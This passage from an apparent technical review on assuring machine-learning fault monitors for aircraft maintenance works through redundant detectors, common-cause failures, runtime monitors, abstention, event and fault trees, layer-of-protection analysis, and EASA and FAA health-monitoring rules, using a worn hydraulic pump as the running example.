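The designers also have to decide what happens when the detectors disagree. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two early systems that faced this problem. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Both responses were safe regardless of which program was right. For a fault monitor, the equivalent is to have the part inspected when the detectors disagree.

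### How much a second detector helps

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of worn pumps. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of worn pumps go undetected by both.

Reliability engineers usually allow for common causes with the beta-factor model. Let *m* be the miss rate of each detector and *β* the share of its misses that come from a cause affecting both. The pair then misses

*β* × *m* + ((1 − *β*) × *m*)².

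The first term covers faults that both detectors miss for a common cause, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. If 30% of each detector's misses have a common cause, the pair misses 0.03 + 0.0049, or about 3.5%, of faults.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Worn pumps that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

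Adding a third detector with the same weakness would lower the 3.5% only to about 3.0%, because the common causes would make it fail too. Reducing the share of failures with common causes from 30% to 15% would lower the 3.5% to 2.2%, so making the two detectors more different helps more than adding another similar one.

The benefit also depends on the alerting rule. The earlier example had 100,000 flights, 100 degraded parts, a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. The table below adds a second detector with the same rates, assuming 30% common-cause misses and independent false alarms.

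| Alerting rule | Miss rate | Faults found | False-alarm rate | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 90 | 2% | 1,998 |
| Alert if either detects a fault | 3.5% | 96.5 | 3.96% | 3,956 |
| Alert only if both do | 16.5% | 83.5 | 0.04% | 40 |

Alerting when either detector fires nearly doubles the false alarms, with about 300 more false alarms for each additional fault found. Requiring both to fire removes almost all false alarms but raises the miss rate to about 17%. The estimate of 40 false alarms is probably too low, because shared causes such as a bad sensor can make both detectors raise false alarms as well as miss faults.

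An airline could use both rules by repairing the part when the detectors agree and asking for a review when only one fires. But in this example, only 13 of the roughly 3,900 alerts from a single detector would be genuine, so staff would soon have reason to ignore them.

Engineers could also reduce misses without a second detector by lowering the first detector's threshold until it gave about 4% false alarms, as the pair does. The second detector is worth adding only if the pair misses fewer faults than this more sensitive single detector.

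Testing the pair is no easier than testing one detector. Engineers still need 299 seeded faults with no joint miss to show directly that both detectors miss the same fault less than 1% of the time. A smaller test provides little evidence about whether their misses are independent. With 30 faults, the chance of seeing no joint miss is 74% if the misses are independent and still 34% if 30% of them have a common cause.

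### Whether separately built detectors fail together

Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986, was the first large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening object. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

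Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the tests. Yet on some inputs, eight versions failed together. If failures were independent, the chance of this happening anywhere in the million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000, even if every version had failed on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the results reject the independence model at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem.

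Before the experiment, Knight and Leveson suspected that people make similar mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. This could also apply to fault detectors. Early wear produces a weak signal, so two detectors may both miss it even if their developers worked independently.

The cost of writing several versions of a program used to limit N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people are experimenting with the method again. But the versions may be less diverse than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models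 make more similar mistakes, and its preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to prevent this.

Two studies show how little a group of similar models can add:

- **Legal questions.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against it.
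- **Forecasts.** In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

If the misses of the two pump detectors had such a correlation, *r*, both detectors would miss a fraction 0.01 + 0.09 × *r* of the worn pumps. With a correlation of 0.77, both would miss 7.9%, so the second detector would remove only about a fifth of the first one's misses. With correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, both would miss 1.9% to 3.7%. This is only an illustration, since a forecast error is not the same as a missed fault.

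Fault detectors could be more diverse than language models, which train on much of the same text. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) is closer to the detectors' situation. It identifies three settings in which separate models are likely to make correlated errors: they learn from the same dataset, use overlapping input features, or build on the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks). The first two are common in fault detection because failure records are scarce and a part may have only a few sensors. None of these studies measured the common-cause share for two detectors on real equipment, so the 30% in the calculation is an assumption, and an airline should not claim the 1% figure without evidence from its own detectors.

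### Fixed limits and data checks

A much simpler barrier is a fixed limit on the sensor reading itself, rather than on the model's score like the 0.8 threshold. If the pump's pressure falls below the limit, the software raises an alert whatever the score is. The model can add earlier alerts but cannot suppress this one.

Suppose the pressure reaches the limit at hour 1,290 and the pump fails 60 hours later. That is enough warning for an airline that needs 40 hours to arrange the repair. If the pressure reached the limit only at hour 1,340, the airline would have 10 hours, and the barrier would turn lost monitoring into late monitoring. Setting the limit closer to normal pressure gives earlier warnings but causes more false alarms.

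Neither the model nor the limit works without good data. Software can check the data before either one uses them:

- **Plausible values.** A negative pressure or an impossible temperature points to a faulty sensor.
- **Frozen values.** A pressure reading that stays constant while the pump changes speed is suspicious.
- **Agreement.** Two sensors that measure the same quantity should give similar values.
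- **Arrival.** The ground system compares the flights in the schedule with the files it has received, and reports any that are missing or incomplete.

When a check fails, the screen should show "no valid result", which staff cannot mistake for "no fault". The ground computer in the 2009 Super Puma accident did not distinguish between the two.

Checking that data has arrived also shortens the time an outage goes unnoticed. In the earlier fallback example, a weekly check of the data link could leave the pump unmonitored for 80 flight hours. An automatic check after every five-hour flight would reduce this to about five hours. By ReMAP's reasoning, the automatic check could also justify a lower severity grade for lost monitoring, provided that mechanics inspect the pump when the check finds an outage.

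### Checks on conditions, inputs and the model

Data can be valid and still be unsuitable for the model. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide the checks for this problem into three types. Applied to the pump monitor, they would work like this:

- **Operating conditions.** Engineers write down the conditions for which they designed the model, such as a range of air temperatures and a phase of flight. A rule rejects any flight outside them. The technical name for these conditions is the operational design domain (ODD).
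- **Unfamiliar data.** The flight is within the approved conditions, but its readings do not resemble the training data. Statistical tests or a second model can detect this. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD).
- **Model scope.** The input looks familiar, but the model's internal values or output differ from those it produced when it was right. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitoring.

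In the earlier example of a model trained only on European flights, a check on operating conditions would reject flights in hotter or more humid air if the engineers had specified temperature and humidity limits. If they had not, a check for unfamiliar data might still detect the difference. The model-scope check addresses errors on familiar-looking data, which the other two checks are not designed to find.

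### What the checks achieved in a landing experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one check of each type on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They used synthetic images and trained the network on 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

The operating-conditions check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with limits for a normal approach. The unfamiliar-data check measured four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, and rejected images with extreme values. The model-scope check rejected results if the values in the network's last layer fell outside the ranges recorded when the network correctly found runways in the training images.

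| Checks in use | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar data | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the checks caught almost half of the network's errors, and each caught some that the others missed. But they also rejected correct runway detections in 31.1% of all test images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability, the share of time the system gives a usable result, is still too low for safety-critical use.

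The result looks even weaker when compared with random rejection. The three checks rejected 40.8% of the images and left wrong results on 10.5% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left wrong results on 12.0%. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the checks accepted. The model-scope check was the most selective, since 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with about 22% for each of the others.

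This comparison is a little unfair to the operating-conditions check. The check is meant to prevent the network from being used in conditions that nobody approved, so it is right to reject a result under those conditions even if the network is correct.

The researchers then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The unfamiliar-data check rejected every image, but the model-scope check left wrong results on 76.9% of them. The model-scope check relies on values from inside the network, and the noise that causes the network's errors can also disturb those values, which is a common-cause failure of the model and its check. The unfamiliar-data check was less effective against medium frosted-glass blur, where it reduced wrong results only from 38.6% of images to 32.7%.

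Lost availability matters less for a slowly wearing pump than for a landing aircraft, because the monitor can check the pump again on the next flight. If the checks reject 41% of flights at random, the chance of five rejections in a row is about 1%. However, rejections are unlikely to be random. An aircraft based at a humid airport might have every flight rejected, leaving its pump unmonitored. The airline therefore needs to limit how many flights can be rejected before mechanics inspect the pump.

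### A test on machine faults

Results from images may not carry over to vibration data. In *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) tested checks for unfamiliar data on recordings from a bearing test rig, covering a healthy bearing and five fault conditions. They trained models on five of these six conditions, tested them on all six, and repeated the experiment until each condition had been the unfamiliar one.

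An ordinary classifier has to assign an unfamiliar fault to one of the conditions it knows, and may call it healthy. Jalayer and colleagues instead compared several predictions for each recording. Their best method was an ensemble of four neural networks with two different designs. They averaged the networks' probabilities for each condition and calculated the entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* × ln *p*,

where *p* is the average probability of one condition and the sum runs over all the conditions the networks know. If all four networks are certain of the same fault, *H* is 0. If two are certain of one fault and two of another, *H* is about 0.69. The software flags the recording as untrustworthy when *H* reaches a threshold.

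| Entropy threshold | Unfamiliar recordings flagged | Familiar recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 97.5% | 10.3% |
| Looser | 89.1% | 1.8% |

The results are much better than those from the landing experiment, but staff might still face many unnecessary checks. Suppose the same rates applied to 10,000 flights, ten of which had an unfamiliar fault. The stricter threshold would flag about ten of those ten flights, along with 1,029 familiar ones. The looser threshold would flag nine, along with 180 familiar ones. Jalayer and colleagues prefer the looser threshold for most practical uses because human review is expensive, but suggest the stricter one for critical applications.

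Results in service are likely to be worse, for two reasons. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping pieces and divided these at random between training and testing. As a result, many of the familiar test pieces partly repeated training data. The researchers also chose the looser threshold with the help of examples of the "unfamiliar" condition, which an airline would not have for a fault nobody has seen. They set the stricter threshold using only familiar data.

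The ensembles handled noise less well. They flagged 80% to 100% of recordings with strong added noise in most cases, but their performance fell sharply when the noise was slight. Slightly noisy recordings look much like clean ones, so the networks may agree even when they are wrong.

Any check for unfamiliar data can miss a new fault. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new fault differs in some other feature, the network may represent it in the same way as a familiar condition. Engineers can test the check on faults held back from training, but they have to assume that future faults will resemble those. The National Academies note that nobody can test this assumption before the system enters service.

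### Abstention

A monitor that can abstain may report "uncertain" instead of "healthy" or "degraded", an approach called selective classification. In chip manufacturing, Yoon and Kang used a model's uncertainty to decide whether software should classify a silicon wafer or refer it to a process engineer (*Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support*, 2026). A pump monitor could raise an alert when the probability of wear is above 80%, take no action below 10%, and refer the cases in between to a specialist.

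*UBMF* (2025) tested abstention on four bearing datasets and one gearbox dataset. Without it, the model's accuracy was below 70% on all five. When the software kept only samples that met a confidence threshold of 0.9, accuracy on those samples rose to between 87.7% and 93.7%. The share of samples kept also matters, because a monitor that answered only the easiest 5% of cases could be very accurate and still leave staff with almost all the work.

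Abstention works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that results given 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) notes that modern deep networks are often poorly calibrated. Suppose a monitor reports 1,000 parts as healthy with 95% confidence, but only 80% of them are. The airline would expect 50 faulty parts but have 200, and no specialist would review any of them.

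A common remedy is temperature scaling. Engineers divide the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that the resulting probabilities match the observed results on test data. This changes the model's confidence but not which answer it ranks first. The correction may stop working if the data in service differ from the test data.

For numerical estimates, the software can use a pessimistic value instead of referring the case. If the pump's remaining life could be anywhere from 80 to 400 hours, the planner would see 80. Fenn and colleagues point out that this design requires trustworthy uncertainty estimates. On unfamiliar data, a model may give a wrong answer with high confidence, so the software neither refers the case nor uses a pessimistic value.

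Even when a system correctly refers a case, the reviewer may get it wrong, as did the clinicians who missed more diagnoses when an AI abstained.

### The active-monitor design

The checks described so far can form part of what aircraft designers call an active-monitor design. The monitor, called a checker here because it checks the software and not the equipment, receives the same input as the complex function. It tests the function's result against rules simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. If the result fails, the checker disconnects it or marks it as invalid. In a fuller version called runtime assurance, the system then switches to a conventional backup.

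The design lets engineers concentrate their assurance work on the simple part. Fenn and colleagues give the example of a checker at level A, the most demanding development assurance level, and a complex function at level C. This would suit learned models well, because the draft ED-324 standard goes no higher than level C. Runtime assurance also has a good record in aviation, and they cite its use in an automatic system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground.

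Fenn and colleagues mainly doubt that the checker can stay simple. A range check on the output may not show whether a learned model's result is safe. The checker may also need to recognise conditions in which the model performs badly, and checks for unfamiliar data are often learned models themselves. If the checker then has to weigh several uncertain signals, it may need machine learning for that decision too. Fenn and colleagues argue that assuring the checker and its backup would then be at least as hard as assuring the original function. Current processes also require a level A checker to detect every failure of the learned function in all operating conditions, and Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is possible.

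A checker can be simpler if it has its own sensor. With a thermometer, it could detect that the air is too hot for the model without analysing the pump data. This works only for conditions that engineers already know to be a problem. Fenn and colleagues also report that proponents of a rival design object to separate sensors. These proponents expect the main system to have better sensors than the checker, so they would have both use the same ones.

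The objection about complexity is particularly strong for fault monitors. A checker for a flight-control system can reject a command that would take the aircraft too low without computing the best command. But to fully check a fault monitor's report that a pump is healthy, a checker must determine whether the pump is worn, which is the monitor's own task. A checker that could do this reliably on every flight would make the learned model unnecessary.

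The checker can be useful even if it detects wear later than the model does. Suppose the model usually detects the pump's wear at hour 1,080, while the checker's fixed pressure limit detects it at hour 1,290. If the model misses the wear, the airline loses 210 hours of warning but still has 60 hours to replace the pump. A simple checker is therefore a useful barrier against wear that eventually lowers the pressure, as long as the limit leaves enough time for the repair. It does not protect against a crack that leaves the pressure normal until the pump breaks.

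## Combining the barriers in one safety assessment

An airline that wants maintenance credit has to show what its barriers achieve together and how that compares with the inspections it wants to give up. The arithmetic is short, but it is hard to decide which barriers fail independently and to avoid counting the same protection twice.

### From intended use to acceptance

Bieber and colleagues worked out the early steps of an assessment in detail and left the last ones for later. Here is the whole procedure for a backup pump, this time one with a P-F interval of 200 flight hours:

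1. State the intended use. The airline wants the monitor to justify inspecting the pump every 600 flight hours, where mechanics now inspect it every 150.
2. Identify the hazards. One is that the pump is wearing but its anomaly score stays below the threshold.
3. Trace the propagation. The task team gets no alert, so nobody plans a repair.
4. Name the safety condition. Monitoring is lost.
5. Grade the severity. The pump's failure is hidden and major, so the lost monitoring is also major.
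6. List the barriers, such as the stretched inspection and a second detector.
7. Calculate the remaining risk, meaning how often the pump will still fail unnoticed with the barriers in place.
8. Decide whether that risk is acceptable.

For step 7, ReMAP had only its preliminary matrix of required assurance, which does not show how much risk remains.

Step 8 involves two comparisons, and a monitor can pass one and fail the other. The first is with the FAA's limit for a major failure, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and the second is with the arrangement that the monitor replaces. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) suggests borrowing an existing regulatory principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a system with machine learning should be no riskier than one without it, or than a human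 doing the job. Aviation guidance contains a similar idea. *Certifiable Condition-Based Maintenance in Civil Aviation*, a German Aerospace Center review by Meissner, Wicke and Wende, says that a monitor that replaces a maintenance task should detect faults at least as well as the task did.

### An event tree for the pump

An event tree starts from one initiating event and splits at each barrier into a success branch and a failure branch. To find how often an outcome occurs, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch on the path to that outcome.

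Suppose the pump begins to wear once per 10,000 flight hours (10⁻⁴ per hour). Under the old arrangement, mechanics inspect it every 150 hours and miss 7% of cases, as in the earlier inspection figures. The pump therefore fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 0.07 = 7 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

The airline now adds a monitor that misses 10% of worn pumps, and extends the interval between inspections to 600 hours. At that interval, mechanics miss 70% of the wear.

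```
 Wear begins     Monitor alerts?   Inspection      Outcome            Rate per
                                   finds it?                          flight hour

              +-- yes (90%) -------------------- repaired in time    9.0 x 10^-5
              |
 10^-4 per ---+
 flight hour  |                 +-- yes (30%) -- repaired in time    0.3 x 10^-5
              +-- no (10%) -----+
                                +-- no (70%) --- fails unnoticed     0.7 x 10^-5
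```

The result is again 7 × 10⁻⁶. On paper, the airline has dropped three inspections out of four at no cost in safety.

That conclusion depends on the mechanics inspecting as carefully as before. If they come to trust the monitor and their chance of noticing wear drops from 90% to 60% per inspection, they will miss 80% of it. The rate rises to 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is still within the limit for a major failure but higher than under the old arrangement. An airline that checked only the limit would not notice that it had made the aircraft slightly less safe.

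### What a fault tree adds

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the unwanted outcome back to its causes. The analyst joins the causes with an AND gate if all of them are necessary and an OR gate if any one is enough.

```
                  Pump fails unnoticed
                           |
                          AND
        +------------------+------------------+
        |                  |                  |
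   Wear begins      Monitoring brings    Inspection
                    no timely repair     misses the wear
                           |
                           OR
        +------------------+------------------+
        |                  |                  |
   Sensor fault      Score stays below   Staff put off
                     the threshold       the repair
```

A list of every cause of "no timely repair" must include staff mishandling an alert, which the event tree left out because it assumed that an alert always leads to a repair. In the Boeing 787 incident, staff deferred the check while the aircraft kept flying. Process engineers conventionally assume that operators mishandle one alarm in ten. If staff mishandle genuine alerts at the same rate, monitoring fails to bring a repair in 10% + 90% × 10% = 19% of cases. With inspections that miss 70%, the rate becomes 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per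 flight hour, above the limit for a major failure.

Staff can also mishandle inspection findings, so a fair comparison needs the same branch in the old arrangement. A mechanic who has seen the wear is probably less likely to doubt it than a specialist looking at a score. But the airline should measure how often staff mishandle findings and alerts, because in this example the response to alerts matters about as much as the model's miss rate.

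A fault tree also reveals shared causes. If the airline adds a second detector that uses the same pressure sensor, "sensor fault" appears under both detectors, which shows the analyst that they are not independent. Dong and colleagues combine fault trees with a hazard and operability study, in which a team systematically examines how a system could deviate from its intended behaviour. They use both to derive targets for individual machine-learning components from a safety target for the whole system.

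### Adding a second detector

Suppose the airline adds a second detector with the same 10% miss rate. If 30% of the misses have a common cause, the earlier formula gives a miss rate of about 3.5% for the pair. The table compares the arrangements, leaving out mishandled alerts.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Unnoticed failures per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection every 150 hours | 10⁻⁴ × 0.07 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
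| Monitor, inspection every 600 hours | 10⁻⁴ × 0.10 × 0.70 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Same, with less careful inspectors | 10⁻⁴ × 0.10 × 0.80 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two detectors with shared causes, less careful inspectors | 10⁻⁴ × 0.035 × 0.80 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two detectors, everything assumed independent | 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 × 0.70 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

With the second detector, the pump fails unnoticed less than half as often as before, even with the shared causes and the less careful inspectors. But an analyst who assumed independence throughout would have claimed a tenfold improvement, and the claimed rate would be four times too low. Most of that error comes from ignoring the detectors' shared causes, and only a little from ignoring the inspectors' reduced care.

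### How far dependence can raise the risk

Barriers of different kinds can also fail together. Early wear produces a weak signal for the model and little for the mechanic to see. The same engineers may also have chosen the alert threshold and written the inspection instructions, basing both on the same mistaken idea of how the pump wears.

Analysts rarely know how strong such links are, but they can work out the worst case. If one barrier misses a fraction *a* of faults and another misses a fraction *b*, the two together cannot miss more than the smaller of *a* and *b*. Independence would give *a* × *b*. Dependence can therefore raise the estimate by a factor of at most

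1 / (the larger of *a* and *b*).

The monitor misses 10% and the 600-hour inspection misses 70%, so the factor is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If the mechanics never found any wear that the monitor had missed, the rate would rise from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. For two detectors that each miss 10%, the factor is 10, because in the worst case the second detector catches nothing that the first missed.

Whether the barriers fail independently matters most when both are good. A weak inspection adds so little protection that it hardly matters whether it fails together with the monitor. But if the airline kept the 150-hour inspection and added the monitor, an analyst assuming independence would claim 7 × 10⁻⁷, while the true figure could be as high as 7 × 10⁻⁶, no better than with the inspection alone.

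### Where assurance enters

None of these trees has a branch for testing, training-data checks or the other assurance barriers. Those barriers instead affect the 10% miss rate and how much confidence it warrants.

By the earlier test bound, 29 seeded faults without a miss support that figure, while ten without a miss support only a miss rate below 26%. With a 26% miss rate and the 600-hour inspection interval, the tree gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the limit for a major failure. The monitor may be the same in both cases, but after only ten test faults the airline knows too little about it to justify the longer interval.

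The same calculation gives the extra testing needed to make up for less careful inspections. If mechanics miss 80% of the wear, the monitor must miss no more than 8.75% of worn pumps to bring the result back to 7 × 10⁻⁶. To support that limit, the monitor must detect 33 seeded faults without a miss, only four more than before.

Crediting "reinforced assurance" as a further layer that stops nine out of ten failures would count it twice and lower the claimed rate to 7 × 10⁻⁷. An analyst can also count a barrier twice when grading severity. If the analyst has already lowered the grade of a missed alert because mechanics will inspect the pump, they cannot also include the inspection as a branch in the tree.

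A controlled introduction is a partial exception because the airline keeps its old inspections while it tests the monitor. Those inspections are a real barrier and belong in the tree, but only until the trial ends.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis, the source of the earlier factor of 10 for an operator's response to an alarm, is a simplified event tree. Engineers round the effect of each safeguard to a factor of ten. They commonly give no credit to a safeguard that reduces risk by less than that. To count as an independent protection layer, a safeguard has to pass three tests:

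- It is effective, meaning that it can stop this particular sequence of events in the time available.
- It is independent of the initiating event and of every other layer that the engineers credit.
- It is auditable, meaning that somebody can check through tests and records that it works and goes on working.

The 150-hour inspection passes as long as the airline measures its mechanics' detection rate. Its risk reduction factor of 14 rounds down to 10, which leaves 10⁻⁵ unnoticed failures per flight hour. The 600-hour inspection fails the effectiveness test because it reduces risk by a factor of only 1.4. If good evidence supports the monitor's 10% miss rate, the monitor passes and also leaves 10⁻⁵ unnoticed failures per flight hour. A second detector that shares the first one's sensor or training data fails the independence test and gets no credit. Expert review also gets no credit against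 a missed alert.

The method therefore gives 10⁻⁵ for the old arrangement, the new one, and the new one with a second detector. It prevents the inflated safety claim of 7 × 10⁻⁷, which is its main purpose. But it cannot show that less careful inspectors make the new arrangement less safe than the old, or that adding the second detector makes it safer than the old.

The three tests also show why assurance is not a layer. Test results and service records are the evidence that a layer, such as a monitor, is effective and auditable. An engineer who counted them as another layer would be treating the evidence for that monitor as a second monitor.

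### The FAA's guidance for helicopters

Aviation authorities have long accepted combinations of barriers. An early example is Miscellaneous Guidance 15 (MG 15), a section of the FAA's helicopter guidance, AC 29-2C, that covers health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS). Lougee (2002), in *HUMS*, listed MG 15's key elements, which include end-to-end criticality assessments and mitigation actions that lower the criticality.

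"End-to-end" means that the assessment follows the data from the sensor through the ground computer to the decision someone makes. This matters because a monitor's ground equipment is often ordinary commercial hardware and software not built to aircraft standards. The misleading screens in the 2009 Super Puma accident were on the ground.

As Meissner and colleagues describe it, applicants first decide whether they want credit, meaning that the monitor will add to, replace or intervene in maintenance or flight operations. They then determine how critical the whole chain is and what integrity it needs. They can meet that requirement by qualifying the monitor and adding mitigating actions. If an independent inspection covers part of the risk, applicants have to prove less about the monitor.

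### EASA's 2024 rules for vibration monitoring

EASA no longer recognises MG 15 for certifying vibration monitoring. *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024) replaced EASA's own guidance on the subject, AMC1 29.1465, with a version that covers what MG 15 used to. With adaptations, the new version also serves as guidance for other kinds of helicopter health monitoring.

Caution is needed because helicopters have so few backups. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2024/009/R* (2024), a helicopter can have more than a hundred critical parts in its rotors and their drive system, and the failure of any one could be catastrophic.

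Applicants who want credit start with the worst consequence of the damage the monitor is meant to find. They may then argue for easier safety objectives on two grounds, which EASA calls alleviating factors.

The first is mitigating actions, such as inspections or other means of monitoring that are fully independent of the vibration monitor. Together, they must give at least one opportunity to detect the damage within a period in which the applicant can show that it is clearly detectable. Two or more opportunities can justify a greater alleviation.

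The second is that the damage rarely begins. It must begin at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁵ per flight hour if it could lead to a catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁴ for a hazardous one and 10⁻³ for a major one. EASA puts more confidence in rates from direct service experience than in rates from similar designs.

The backup pump is not a rotor part, but it shows how strict the first condition is. With a P-F interval of 200 hours, inspections every 150 hours always give one opportunity. Two opportunities would require an inspection every 100 hours. Inspections every 600 hours give an opportunity in only a third of cases, so the stretched inspection would qualify for no alleviation. This agrees with the result from layer of protection analysis and is stricter than the event tree, which still gave the inspection credit for 30% of the wear. The pump easily meets the second condition for a major failure,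 since its wear begins at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. It would only just meet the condition for a hazardous failure and would fail the one for a catastrophic failure by a factor of ten.

EASA also warns of a subtle form of double counting. A part may have a good service record because mechanics replace it early. If the airline uses that record to justify the monitor, and then uses the monitor to justify replacing the part later, the record no longer applies. The 10⁻⁴ at the start of the pump's event tree could be wrong for the same reason.

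A monitor can also help without receiving any credit. EASA allows manufacturers to install one only for extra information, but the documents must state that it brings no safety benefit. GPMS International, the helicopter-monitoring company, objected in comments published by EASA that this "promotes a falsity". The wording does seem too strong as a statement of fact, because such a monitor may well catch a failing bearing. But it makes sense as a rule for assigning credit, since it keeps an operator from dropping an inspection because of a monitor that nobody has assessed.

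### Airbus's objection to multiplying the requirements

An earlier draft of these rules was much stricter. For a catastrophic failure, it allowed the damage to begin no more than once per 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). Airbus Helicopters pointed out that in some cases the draft would also require the monitor to fail no more often than that. Multiplying the two limits gives 10⁻¹⁴, far below the usual limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophe. Airbus argued that manufacturers would have to duplicate or even triplicate the monitor, and would probably decide not to install one.

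Airbus gave the example of spalling, the flaking of the track in which a bearing's balls or rollers run. It put the usual rate of spalling at 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and gave 10⁻⁴ for failure of the chip detector that should catch the metal flakes. It said that together these meet the target of 10⁻⁹.

That calculation is too generous. Both figures are rates per flight hour, so multiplying them is right only if somebody checks about once every flight hour that the detector works. If a broken detector can go unnoticed for 100 hours, the chance that it has already failed rises to about 1%, and the combined rate can reach 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the target. The same correction raises Airbus's 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹², which is still a thousand times below the limit for a catastrophe. Airbus's complaint about the draft therefore holds, but its example does not show that ordinary bearings meet the target.

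Airbus also proposed a table that would set the monitor's development assurance level according to which of the two alleviating factors applied. For a catastrophic failure, a monitor with neither factor would need level A, the most demanding, and a monitor with both would need level C. The proposal sensibly avoided double counting by not letting a chip detector that the certification rules already require count as a mitigating action, though the detector could count in the estimate of how often damage goes undetected.

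EASA formally rejected the comment, saying that key elements did not match its view or a consolidated view from industry. But it changed the rules after further discussion with the working group. The final limit for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁵, the figure that Airbus had given for spalling, and the limit for hazardous failures rose from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. EASA also separated the numerical objectives from those for development rigour, and let applicants propose intermediate solutions for cases that fall between the steps.

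### Who decides how much is enough

The rules for aircraft other than helicopters are less specific. The FAA's AC 43-218, from 2022, covers the authorisation of integrated health management on aircraft in operation. Meissner and colleagues compared it with MG 15 and two other sets of guidance, and found that each covers only part of the chain from sensor to maintenance decision. None gives adequate guidance on the minimum performance of a diagnosis or prediction, so an airline whose monitor misses 10% of worn pumps cannot tell from them whether that rate is acceptable. They also contain very little on the skills and training that staff need.

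For engines, SAE International's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP5987A, 2024) sets out a process and a checklist for the whole chain, including ground equipment, and gives examples of successful applications. It expressly leaves open the question "how much mitigation and evidence are enough?" The applicant and the regulator settle the criticality and the mitigation between them.

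There is a fair argument for letting regulators decide this case by case. The right answer depends on the part, how fast it fails and what else would catch the fault, so a single figure for every monitor would be too strict for some and too lax for others. The drawback is that applicants cannot tell in advance what evidence to collect, and two regulators may decide similar cases differently. EASA's test of one or two detection opportunities is a good compromise because it is specific enough to check and still adapts to how quickly each part fails.

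### Updating the numbers in service

All these assessments use figures from before the monitor enters service. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe a way to keep them up to date. They draw the barriers on bow-tie diagrams and assign each barrier an *integrity*, the probability that it works when needed. A risk model connects these probabilities to the likelihood of each consequence.

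Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to follow the runway's centre line. One barrier disengages the network if it can no longer be relied on. In 32 invented flight tests, this barrier worked 24 times, so its estimated integrity is 24/32, or 75%. In the next ten taxi operations, the operator lets the aircraft wander further before the barrier acts, and the barrier fails to meet its original requirement four times. The new estimate pools both sets of results:

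(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%.

Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the centre line is obscured. The probability of running off the side of the runway then rises by about half, from about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the probability reaches 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the original figure. The risk can rise this much before any aircraft has left the runway. They call this gradual loosening of safeguards *practical drift*. An airline would be doing much the same if it kept lengthening its inspection interval because nothing had gone wrong.

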